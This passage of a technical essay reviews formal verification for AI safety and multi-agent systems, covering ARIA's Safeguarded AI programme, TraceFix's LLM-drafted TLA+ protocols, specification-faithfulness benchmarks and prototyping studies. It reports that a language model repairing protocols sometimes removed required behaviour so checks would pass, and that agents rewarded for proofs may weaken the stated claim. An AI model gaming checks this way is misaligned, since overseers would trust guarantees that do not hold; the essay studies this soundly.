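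- Guarantees may be possible only for short periods.
- AI will help with writing proofs, but much less with modelling, which is the harder part.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without precise data about the starting conditions. Ammann's example is deciding whether a virus can infect people. Predicting the course of an illness would require an impossible amount of detail, but a checker might instead compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus would be safe in this respect. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because an over-approximation usually rules out some acceptable cases.

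Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, doubts that anyone can build a model of this kind. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that biological proposals of this sort would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that useful over-approximations of the real world are feasible. The proposal needs a model that includes everything that could really happen but is still narrow enough to prove something. A model in which anything can happen is always an over-approximation, but no AI would pass a check against it.

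Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model, one of which is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This formula supports Dickson's point about short periods, because an error rate of 0.1% per step gives a guarantee of 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The formula also requires a trustworthy value for *ε*, which may be as hard to obtain as the model itself.

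They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because an AI that wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. Finally, they answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't make the guarantee strong.

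Ammann would add a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a simpler backup controller when the two differ. The guarantee could then cover a shorter period, because the verifier would only have to show that the backup can still take over safely during the next few steps. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but considers it pointless if there really is a guarantee. That seems too strong, since the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong, although this helps only if there is still time to react.

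The two sides are closer to agreement on where the method applies. Ammann thinks it is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates choose such well-understood settings when they discuss feasibility, but point to much broader dangers when they explain why the work matters.

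The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme no longer needed to develop specialised AI, because general models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The planned toolkit would also cover more kinds of system, including multi-agent systems that people can audit. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves £18 million into this toolkit and makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical processes, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page.

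ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and doesn't say that modelling physical systems had proved too difficult. Still, the change postpones the test that would do most to settle the dispute. Even Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Some physical applications continue, including a project that models pharmaceutical supply chains, and the 2026 plan lists energy, transport and medical devices as later aims. According to the plan, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to examine carefully. The plan also suggests that verification in subjects such as climate and macroeconomics may have to aim for a consistent model instead of a correct one.

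## Using a language model to draft and repair the specification

Teams of language-model agents often fail because of how they are set up. Cemri and Pan (2025) led the work on MAST, a taxonomy that sorts these teams' failures into 14 kinds, and applied it to records of more than 1,600 runs. A little over 40% of the failures concerned system design, including how the system specified tasks and roles, and about a third concerned coordination between agents. In the rest, the agents stopped too soon or checked their results badly. The runs used older language models, such as GPT-4o, so the proportions have probably changed.

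Model checking can address only some of these failures. MAST classes an agent ignoring its instructions as a design failure, but checking the instructions would not prevent it. MAST also covers only teams that share a workspace and a coordinating program. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents with separate owners fail in other ways too, such as when one agent never discovers that another has the ability it needs.

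Designers can check a team's coordination rules before running the team, but someone must first write the rules formally, and this used to take most of the work. NASA's model of the Remote Agent took about 12 times as long to build as to check. Cheng and colleagues estimate that modelling a real system takes months to years of expert work. A language model can produce a draft in minutes. The draft is often wrong, but a model checker can show exactly how it goes wrong, and the language model can then try to fix it.

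### Drafting the protocol

TraceFix, which Xia published in May 2026, automates this loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task in English. It lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels between them, with the types of message that each channel may carry. A program rejects the list if, for example, a channel leads to an agent that doesn't exist.
2. The language model writes each agent's coordination steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary pseudocode and translates automatically into TLA+. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the code says "either … or", and the checker tries both.
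3. TLC searches the reachable states for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when the agents have finished.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and rewrites the steps, leaving the list of agents, locks and channels unchanged. TLC then checks the new version.

Xia tested this on 48 tasks of three difficulty levels, such as writing a paper together or sharing laboratory instruments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the protocols. Thirty passed at once, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs:

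| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed at once | Repairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Medium | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Hard | 16 | 4 | 21 |

On average, a finished protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33. TLC took less than a minute for each final check, so the language model accounted for most of the time.

Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repairs. In seven of these, an agent committed to waiting for one message when a different one was going to arrive. In six others, an agent finished while other agents still needed it. Five more repairs followed searches that timed out, three fixed syntax errors, and one dealt with an unread message.

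All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt. One was the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which seven agents around a table share seven forks and each needs two to eat. Claude had them pick up the forks in a fixed order, which is the same rule that prevents deadlock with numbered locks. Claude may have reproduced this solution from its training data, since the problem is decades old.

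Xia concludes that every failure arose from messages combined with retries, choices or long exchanges, but one of Xia's examples doesn't quite fit. In a software-development task, the first protocol let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and the testing agent hold the build server while waiting for the repository. This is the two-agent, two-lock deadlock again. Claude applied the ordering rule when locks were the whole problem, but missed it here, where they were a small part of a larger one.

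### An analyst that leaves too early

In one of the hard tasks, seven agents write a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst that makes the figures, a reviewer and an editor-in-chief. They share six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock in Claude's first protocol and printed a counterexample of 97 steps, which comes down to this:

1. Each researcher tells the analyst that its data is ready, and the analyst returns the figures. After serving all four, the analyst finishes.
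2. The reviewer asks researcher D to revise its section.
3. D goes back to the start of its loop and again tells the analyst that its data is ready. The analyst has gone, so nobody reads the message.
4. D waits for new figures, the reviewer waits for D's revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval. None of them can continue.

A trial run in which the reviewer accepts every section would never show this fault. Claude repaired it by making the analyst accept requests from any researcher in any order and stay active until every researcher has marked itself as done. The reviewer had a similar fault because it stopped after a fixed number of approvals. In a second repair, Claude replaced the count with a message from each researcher that its review is finished. TLC then searched 7.7 million states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

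### What happened when the agents ran

A checked protocol is useful only if the agents follow it. TraceFix copies each agent's checked steps into its prompt, and a monitor rejects any message or lock request that isn't on the original list. Xia compared this arrangement with three others on all 48 tasks, with zero, one or two deliberately injected faults. Two small language models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, played the agents, and three repetitions of each combination made 3,456 runs. With gpt-5-mini, the results were:

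| Arrangement | What guides or controls the agents | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | Checked steps in the prompt, and the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt only | Protocol-based prompts, without the monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediated | A mediator that handles every lock and message | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
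| Chat only | Discussion in a shared chat room | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress. The mediator prevented most of these failures but could not adapt when an agent's tool failed unexpectedly, so many runs stopped a few objectives short. The monitor left agents free to work around such problems. The chat-only agents had no locks, and 61% of their tool calls tried to use a resource that another agent was using. They are a weak baseline because few developers would let agents share a build server without locks.

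With the weaker gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated runs and by 30 to 36 points in the others. Xia credits the checked protocol with halving the loss. However, the prompt-only agents, whose prompts were also based on the protocol, lost about as much as the chat-only agents. The benefit seems to come from enforcing the rules, at least for agents this weak.

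To isolate the effect of checking, Xia ran a smaller experiment on 15 tasks, comparing a protocol that had failed TLC with one that had passed for each task, under the same monitor and fault settings. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the protocols that had failed and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with those that had passed. Average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest in runs without injected faults and larger in runs with one or two, as one would expect if the first drafts mostly mishandle retries.

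This is good evidence that the repairs removed faults that matter in practice. The comparison excludes the 30 tasks that passed immediately, because they had no failed version to compare, so the average benefit over all 48 tasks would be smaller. The 270 runs also come from only 15 pairs of protocols, so a few unusual pairs could shift the result considerably.

The software-development task shows that such faults can be hard to detect by running the system. Its unrepaired protocol contained the lock cycle, but none of its nine runs ended in deadlock or livelock, so counting deadlocks would not have distinguished it from the repaired version. Average completion still fell to 79% with one injected fault and 71% with two, while the repaired protocol always reached 100%. The lock cycle may not have caused this loss, because the unrepaired protocol also had a reviewer that left too early.

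Stronger language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, have appeared since. They would probably write more protocols correctly on the first attempt, and stronger agents might recover from some faults that stopped gpt-5-mini. The 17-point gap may therefore be different with other models.

Some teams can avoid the problem. Xia points out that coding agents can each work on their own copy of the files, but nobody can copy a laboratory instrument. A single agent doing the same jobs in sequence cost about $0.10 per run instead of $0.19, but took around three times as long.

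### What a passed check leaves out

The checked model limits each channel to three waiting messages, and TLC treats a fourth as a violation. If a protocol passes, its queues never need more room, so it must also pass with higher limits. Xia rechecked the five hard tasks with the most channels at limits of three, five and seven, and four passed each time. The fifth, a factory scheduling task, ran out of time at all three limits, even with five minutes per search. Xia explains that some hard tasks need a lower limit or simpler retries before a search will finish. If lowering the limit is enough to complete a search without violations, the lower limit must be cutting some runs short, so the guarantee for that task is weaker than for the others.

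TraceFix doesn't check liveness, which matters because MAST's failures include agents that repeat finished steps and agents that don't notice when to stop.

The order of an agent's steps also depends on its prompt. The monitor checks that the developer may lock the build server, but not that the developer has released the repository first. An agent that skips a step can bring back a deadlock that Claude had removed, and Xia attributes the remaining deadlocks in the monitored runs to skipped steps. A program that tracked each agent's position in the protocol could prevent them. ZipperGen, the tool for message sequence charts, already works similarly.

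The most worrying limit is that a search that runs out of time gives no counterexample to learn from. Claude responded by removing branches and retries to make the protocol smaller, and sometimes removed behaviour that the task needed. For example, if researchers should be able to revise as often as necessary, a protocol that allows only one revision is much easier to search, and it passes. In the paired experiment, the advantage of checked protocols was mixed for these tasks, with no difference between the two versions on one task and only a moderate difference on another.

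TLC can't detect this because its checks are the same for every task and don't test the work itself. In the extreme case, a protocol in which every agent finishes immediately would pass them all vacuously, because it has no deadlock, held locks or unread messages.

Other repair loops also change the meaning of what they repair. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. A common cause was a small slip, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the statement, so the loop corrected the student's mistake, despite an instruction to preserve it.

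### Reciting Raft instead of modelling Etcd

It's hard to measure how well a protocol for a new team fits the task, because there is no code to compare it with. Measurement is easier when a language model describes an existing system. In SysMoBench, Cheng and colleagues gave language models the code of 11 real systems and scored the resulting TLA+ models in four stages: whether the syntax is valid, whether TLC can run the model, whether its steps match recordings of the real system, and whether it satisfies the expected properties.

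In a 2025 test, all four language models described a simple spinlock well. When prompted directly to describe Etcd, a data store that uses the Raft consensus protocol, only Claude Sonnet 4 got past the first stage, and its TLA+ model matched 7.7% of the actions in the code.

The same group has since repeated the test with newer language models. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports nearly perfect syntax, but average scores of about 46% for matching the real system and 41% for the properties. Scores for the properties ranged from 16% for the weakest language model to 81% for Gemini 3.1.

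In one failed attempt, Claude produced a polished model of Etcd that passed the syntax check and ran in TLC. But the model was essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper, and had little to do with how Etcd works.

A language model's description of ZooKeeper, a coordination service whose servers vote for a leader, shows two more specific errors:

- Each real server remembers only the latest vote from every other server. The TLA+ model kept the old votes as well, so a server that changed its mind could appear with two votes. This adds states that the real system never reaches.
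- When a real server receives a vote from a later round, it first moves its own clock forward and then handles the vote. The TLA+ model combined the two steps and simply refused such votes. This removes states that the real system reaches in every election.

With both errors, the model is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, so neither its passes nor its counterexamples are reliable.

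These scores are for language models that write a specification without exploring the system themselves. According to SIGOPS, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can read a whole repository and decide what to model, already write specifications well. Specula, an agent built for this task, gets full marks for both conformance and properties, though the team that built it also runs the benchmark.

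*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, April 2026) reports a similar result on much smaller programs. Eight open-weight language models translated 400 short Python programs into TLA+. The best, DeepSeek-V3, produced a TLA+ model that TLC could run for 66% of the programs within three attempts. On average, its TLA+ models contained about half of the states in a reference model. Rewriting each program as an explicit state machine first raised the share of states to 69%, but fewer of the TLA+ models ran.

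The study left out the strongest language models of the time and used only single-threaded programs, so it is weak evidence about multi-agent protocols. The similarity score also ignores extra states, so a model with ZooKeeper's surplus votes would lose no points as long as it also contained the correct states. The effort required to produce the reference models is perhaps more informative. GPT-4o drafted them, and three experienced programmers then spent two months comparing them with the code and correcting them.

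### Who checks the meaning

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. It warns that "the model is not the code" and "the spec is not the intent", and that either mismatch can go unnoticed when a language model writes everything and nobody reviews it. It also argues that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification work and so gains if customers decide they need experts. But most of their evidence, including the SysMoBench results, comes from other groups.

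Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. A programmer can confirm each such bug in the code without having to trust the specification. When a specification passes every check, there is no bug to confirm, so its accuracy matters much more.

Tolmach and Klaus illustrate the danger with an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), which tests how faithfully language models formalise mathematical reasoning. The example starts with the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). A specialised language model wrote the claim in Lean but declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and Lean can prove the statement. All four specialised models in the study often made false claims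 provable in ways like this, while general-purpose models did so much less.

Similar errors occur in specifications of programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on writing specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, specified 77.8% correctly, and the other leading models 51% to 58%. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong answers, and some rejected correct ones. Suppose, for example, that a program must find the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain a 20 would also accept the last 20.

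Agarwal and colleagues caught such errors by testing the specifications against thousands of answers known to be right or wrong, including answers for inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. When they asked a language model to judge the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the faulty ones. Designers of a new agent team rarely have such a collection, but they can write a few example runs by hand and test whether the specification allows the good ones and forbids the bad ones.

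Another approach makes the language model's judgement more independent. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, noticed that a language model tends to approve a specification too readily if it has already seen the requirement. If it has been told that the program should sort a list, it is likely to report that the specification describes sorting. In their tool, one language model translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares the translation with the requirement. For example, a specification that says only that the output is in increasing order would accept a program that always returns an empty list. The translation won't mention that the output must contain the original items, so the comparison can expose the omission.

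Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. It recognised 94.5% of the faulty contracts in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones. All of the faulty contracts had passed Dafny's own verification. The tool caught 88% of the faulty Lean statements, compared with 96% for a single well-informed prompt, but raised far fewer false alarms. Its advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge. The tests covered single programs and theorems, and a 17-channel protocol would be much harder to summarise in a paragraph of English.

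People therefore still have to decide what they meant, and it helps to ask them early. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that developers make fewer mistakes on benchmark problems when a tool asks them to clarify their requirements. For a system like TraceFix, the designers could list a few things that must remain possible, such as a researcher revising a section twice and still having it accepted. If the language model cannot edit this list, and TLC checks the protocol against it after every repair, TLC will reject a protocol that passes the other checks only because the second revision was removed.

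## Building a prototype from the checked specification

A model checker can confirm that every offer in the repaired agora gets an answer. But a buyer who rejects every offer also satisfies that property, and so does a seller who asks £820 for a £20 lamp. A prototype lets designers see such behaviour, which the specification permits but nobody wants. It can also show that the system is too slow, that the specification lacks a requirement, or that users dislike what they asked for.

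A prototype that Burmeister and colleagues built at the car maker Daimler in 2008 revealed several such problems. Winikoff and Cranefield reproduce a page of the team's account. The prototype used belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents to manage a business process. The agents ran the process model directly, and software generated the users' screens from the same model. The prototype gave people a separate to-do item for every input, and the team concluded that real users would need items that group related inputs. The team also learned that changing one true-or-false variable could start many goals and skip others, a connection the goal diagram did not show. Parts of the starting model, which came from an earlier demonstrator on another agent platform, behaved differently in the prototype because the two platforms interpreted some constructs differently. A formal check would not have caught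 this, because it relies on a single interpretation.

### From protocol to population

Vasconcelos and colleagues generate their agents from the same description that they use for the structural check. For each role, their software goes through the edges of a scene and writes one rule per edge. On the edge from w0 to w1, where the buyer asks for an item, the rules are roughly:

- Buyer in w0: send the request, then continue from w1.
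- Seller in w0: wait for the request, then continue from w1.

If a message doesn't involve a role, agents in that role simply move to the next state. The result is a skeleton, a short Prolog program that follows the protocol but contains no logic for making decisions. It has blanks for items and prices, and where several edges leave a state, Prolog takes the first rule that succeeds.

The designer then customises the skeleton by adding data, conditions and calculations. In the market, each agent gets a list of stock and a record of its messages. An editing tool adds these to every affected rule at once, so the designer can't forget one. The designer can also leave a choice open and list its possible values, which the tool turns into a menu. The market has two such choices:

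- **The seller's margin.** Greedy sellers have a margin of 40 and considerate sellers a margin of 10.
- **The buyer's patience.** A buyer collects between 1 and 20 offers before it accepts the cheapest. A hasty buyer takes the first offer.

A population is a pair ⟨Π, *n*⟩, where Π is a customised program and *n* is the number of copies. A prototype consists of the protocol and a set of populations, such as 30 hasty buyers, 10 cautious buyers, 15 greedy sellers and 5 considerate ones. The platform runs each agent as a separate process and records every message. Designers can then change the numbers and run the market again.

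The seller's pricing rule, as printed, shows why even a simple prototype is worth running. The rule sets the price at the retail price plus the retail price times the margin, but the margins are evidently percentages and the rule doesn't divide them by 100. A greedy seller therefore asks 41 times the retail price, or £820 for a £20 lamp, and a considerate seller asks £220. The structural check can't detect this error because it doesn't cover prices, but anyone who read the messages from a first run would notice it at once. Vasconcelos and colleagues give no results from any run of this market.

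### How long a buyer should wait

The protocol lets a buyer collect any number of offers, so it leaves open how many are worth waiting for. Suppose somebody has corrected the margins, so that greedy sellers ask £28 and considerate ones £22. If offers come equally often from both kinds, a buyer who waits for *n* offers pays £28 only when all *n* are greedy. The average price is then:

22 + 6 × (1/2)ⁿ

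Suppose also that each further offer the buyer waits for brings a 10% risk that other buyers take the last lamp.

| Offers awaited | Average price | Chance of getting a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £25.00 | 100% |
| 2 | £23.50 | 90% |
| 3 | £22.75 | 81% |
| 5 | £22.19 | 66% |
| 20 | £22.00 | 14% |

With these numbers, few buyers would want to wait for more than two or three offers. But the 10% is invented. The real risk depends on how many other buyers are hasty, and that may change once users see which setting works better. Sellers face a similar choice, since considerate ones earn less per sale but sell more. The considerate sellers' advantage also depends on the buyers, because a hasty buyer never compares prices.

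The result of a run can also depend on how the prototype works. The administrator program keeps all the agents in a scene in step, so a hasty buyer probably can't finish before a cautious one in the same scene. The simulation would then remove the risk that the designer wants to measure. Running several copies of the scene at once, which the platform allows, might solve this, but the designer would have to make sure that buyers in different copies compete for the same lamps.

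### Whether customising can break what was checked

Vasconcelos and colleagues write that their customised example keeps all the behaviour of the original skeleton. But their tool also lets designers edit the code freely, and the edited code is not guaranteed to keep that behaviour.

Even small changes made with the tool can break a checked property. If a designer only adds conditions to rules, without changing the messages or the order of states, the customised agents can't do anything the protocol forbids, so safety properties about message order still hold. But an added condition can leave an agent unable to proceed. Suppose a buyer waits for five offers in a market with three sellers, each of which makes one offer. After the third offer, the buyer waits in w2 for a fourth that never comes. The original agora has a silent edge out of w2, but the buyer won't take it if its program blocks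 until a message arrives, or if the designer removed that rule. In either case the buyer is stuck, even though the protocol still passes the structural check.

Customising doesn't necessarily fix the protocol's failure to check stock either. The printed rule for making an offer passes along the seller's stock list without checking it, so a seller can offer a lamp it doesn't have.

The safest remedy is to add each new condition to the model and check it again, in this case with different numbers of sellers and offers awaited. Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that any program outsiders bring to the market act through a generated agent, which would offer it the permitted choices and send the messages. The program could still choose badly or not at all, but it couldn't send a message that the protocol forbids.

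### Running the specification itself

A generated skeleton is so close to the protocol that running it is almost the same as running the specification. Computer scientists have disagreed about whether specifications should be executable.

Hayes and Jones argued against executable specifications in *Specifications Are Not (Necessarily) Executable* (1989). They wanted a specification to state what is required as clearly as possible, and thought that making it executable pushes the writer into describing how to achieve it. If the market has to pair ten buyers with ten sellers at the lowest total price, the specification can simply require that no other pairing costs less. To make it run, the writer has to supply a method for finding the best pairing, which is harder to read, and programmers may copy that method even if a better one exists. No program can test requirements that concern infinitely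 many cases by checking each case. Hayes and Jones also pointed out that reasoning about a specification can cover all inputs, while running it covers only the ones somebody tries.

Fuchs replied in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (1992) by rewriting their examples in a logic language that a computer can run. Many of the new versions generate possible answers and test each against the stated requirement, so they stay close to the original and need no clever algorithm. Customers can then try out a specification before the system is built. But this method is slow, so they can try only small cases. Ten buyers and ten sellers have 3,628,800 possible pairings, and 20 of each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

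For agent protocols, Fuchs seems to have the stronger case. Model checking already requires a description from which a tool can compute the next states, and such a description is nearly executable. The properties being checked need not be executable. But the concern about accidental detail still applies. Because Prolog takes the first rule that succeeds, a run of the skeleton shows only one of the choices the protocol leaves open, and an observer may mistake that choice for a rule of the market. Vasconcelos and colleagues let designers replace this default with their own way of choosing, which could be random.

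### Prototyping teams against specifying teams

In *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) had seven student teams build the same interactive program for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams first wrote requirements and design specifications. The other three had to build and try out a prototype by the middle of the ten-week project. Boehm and colleagues rated each finished program from 0 to 10 on four qualities.

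Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the average results and add a follow-up from 1990, in which two teams in Denmark built the same product with a mixture of both methods:

| | Specifying | Prototyping | Mixed, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
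| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40% less code and worked about 45% fewer hours than the specifying teams. Their products were easier to use and learn, while the specifying teams' products did more and failed less often. The ratings for these four qualities add up to almost the same total for both groups, 18.17 and 18.23. The specifying teams also produced more coherent designs and had less trouble putting the parts together, which matters more in a system with many interacting agents.

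The prototyping teams had some advantages unrelated to the method. Their members averaged 53 months of programming experience, compared with 36 for the other teams, and 18 months of Pascal experience, compared with 7. The task also suited them, because about 70% of the code was for the user interface and only 5% to 7% was for the calculations, which were already worked out in a textbook. With only three teams in one group and four in the other, one unusually good team could noticeably shift its group's average. The specifications were also apparently written for people to read, so the experiment doesn't measure what a model checker would have added.

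The mixed teams received the highest ratings, but they also worked longer, had better tools and fewer other courses, and helped to design the experiment. Two of the three people who rated their products had also supervised these teams. The result is encouraging for combining the methods, but it doesn't show that combining them caused the higher ratings.

Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggest that both methods may work because developers writing the final program are thinking carefully about the problem for the second time. This could explain why the two groups' totals were so close. If so, a team that specifies, prototypes and then writes the final code would think the problem through a third time, though the experiments didn't test this.

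### The cost of late errors

Advocates of early checking often argue that errors become far more expensive to fix over time. In the figures usually quoted from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix immediately costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Boehm's historical curve rises a hundredfold before delivery for large projects but is flatter for small ones.

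*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this effect back to Boehm's book or related works. The book's curve for large systems is based on 1970s data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and the individual data points are no longer available. A later NASA paper listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects, and several of the others used made-up examples.

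Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. They divided the time that developers spent in each review or test by the number of defects it removed, so the results include time spent looking for errors as well as fixing them. The median time per requirements error was 13 minutes in the requirements review, 10 in unit tests, 33 in integration tests and 24 in system tests. Design errors took 11 minutes in the design review and 13 in system tests. The only statistically significant increase in the study was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes in the requirements review and 24 in unit tests.

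The times varied so much that the study is better evidence against a fiftyfold rise than against a doubling. The projects were also small, with a median of 61 days and six people. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method built around careful reviews that is developed and promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. About a quarter of the fixes were simple documentation changes. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep rises before delivery too. This is a fair answer to those studies, but it doesn't show what an error costs once customers depend on the product. At a workshop they cite, participants from Toshiba and IBM put the ratio between post-delivery and early fixes in large projects at well over 100 to 1, again without publishing the data.

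Testers may never see some ordering errors in multi-agent systems, as with the Remote Agent's deadlock. This is a better argument for formal checking than a fixed multiplier, which a team shouldn't use as justification. A flat average for ordinary defects doesn't weaken the argument about ordering errors.

### Trillions of paths in 62 actions

Winikoff and Cranefield show that running a prototype many times, instead of checking its specification, gives little assurance for BDI agents. They analyse a program with only 62 actions and three levels of goals, in which every goal has two plans. Each plan in the upper levels has two subgoals, with one action before, between and after them, and each plan at the bottom level is a single action.

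Suppose that a plan has *S* successful paths and *F* failed ones. If a goal can't try its second plan after the first fails, it has 2*S* successful paths. If it can, it has:

2*S* + 2*FS*

The second term counts the paths on which one plan fails and the other then succeeds, in either order. At the bottom level *S* and *F* are both 1, so a goal has four successful paths instead of two. Each plan one level up needs two such goals to succeed, so it has 4 × 4 = 16 successful paths. It also has 31 ways to fail. The goal above it therefore has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful paths. One more level gives the total:

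| Levels of goals | Successful paths without a second plan | Successful paths with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and usually far fewer. The published diagram of Daimler's agents has 57 goals. Even if every plan in that system were a single action, trying alternative plans would raise the number of successful paths from 294,912 to almost a trillion.

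The same mechanism makes the agents reliable. In a larger program with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, where each action fails 5% of the time, alternative plans reduce the chance that the main goal fails from 72% to 0.8%. But they also make failures hard to study, because there are trillions of failing paths and a tester rarely sees one.

Testers don't have to cover every path. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculates that 141 tests are enough to take every branch of the 62-action program at least once. That is feasible, but engineers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum standard. The tests might make plan A fail and plan B fail, but never both in the same run. The combination can matter in an agent program, since plan A may have locked a door before it failed, and plan B may need that door open. If the model records whether the door is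 locked, a model checker can cover such combinations with less work, because many paths lead to the same state.

Not every question should go to the checker, however. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of agent systems*, asks how people can gain confidence that agents will behave appropriately once they are in use, and concludes that formal verification alone is too narrow. In the market, for example, a proof that every offer gets an answer is useful, but it wouldn't reassure a customer who had just been asked for £820.

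### Dividing the questions

Mathiassen and colleagues distinguish two sources of difficulty. A task is complex if there is a lot of relevant information to deal with, and uncertain if relevant information is missing or unreliable. Analysis helps with complexity and experiments help with uncertainty, but each adds to the other problem. A simplified model makes people uncertain whether it fits the world, and a prototype produces new information that somebody has to organise. Most designs therefore need both, and a team could divide the work as follows:

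1. Run the structural check first, because there is no point in watching a prototype get stuck in a state that has no way out.
2. For each open question, ask the future users to describe a run that would count as a failure. If they can't agree on one, build a throwaway prototype before writing the property. This is often necessary for screens, and for any service that the users have never had before.
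3. If a single bad run would be unacceptable, and it might depend on timing or on a rare failure, use the checker. "Can a seller sell one lamp twice?" is such a question.
4. If the question is how often, how fast or how much, use a prototype with several mixtures of agents. A probabilistic model can help to compare designs, but the swarm study shows how far its predictions can be from the results of a simulation.
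5. If the model needs a number that nobody knows, such as how often messages get lost, measure it with a small prototype before running the check.
6. Keep the prototype away from real money and equipment until the relevant safety properties have passed.
7. When a run shows something unwanted, write it down as a property and check the design again. The buyer that waited for a fourth offer, for example, leads to the requirement that a buyer who has heard from every seller can always leave.

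## Testing whether the code still matches the specification

Even after a design has passed its checks, programmers may misread the specification, or later change the code without consulting it. The Raft consensus protocol, for example, has a published TLA+ specification and a detailed guide for programmers. Yet Lim reports in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every Raft implementation it tested.

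Programmers also deliberately depart from specifications to make code faster. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) gives an example from ZooKeeper, whose code uses several concurrent operations for what its protocol treats as one step. Checking a model of the protocol can't reveal faults that occur when something else happens between those operations.

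### Checking a log against the specification

In trace validation, the running program logs its steps, and a model checker tests whether the specification allows that sequence. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe how to do this with TLC:

1. Programmers add a logging call wherever the code completes a step of the specification, typically where it sends or receives a message, takes a lock or saves data.
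2. They run the program and merge the logs of all its processes in time order.
3. They write a constrained version of the specification, in which each step must agree with the next line of the log.
4. TLC searches this version. The log passes if some run matches it to the last line. Otherwise, TLC can show the longest match it found.

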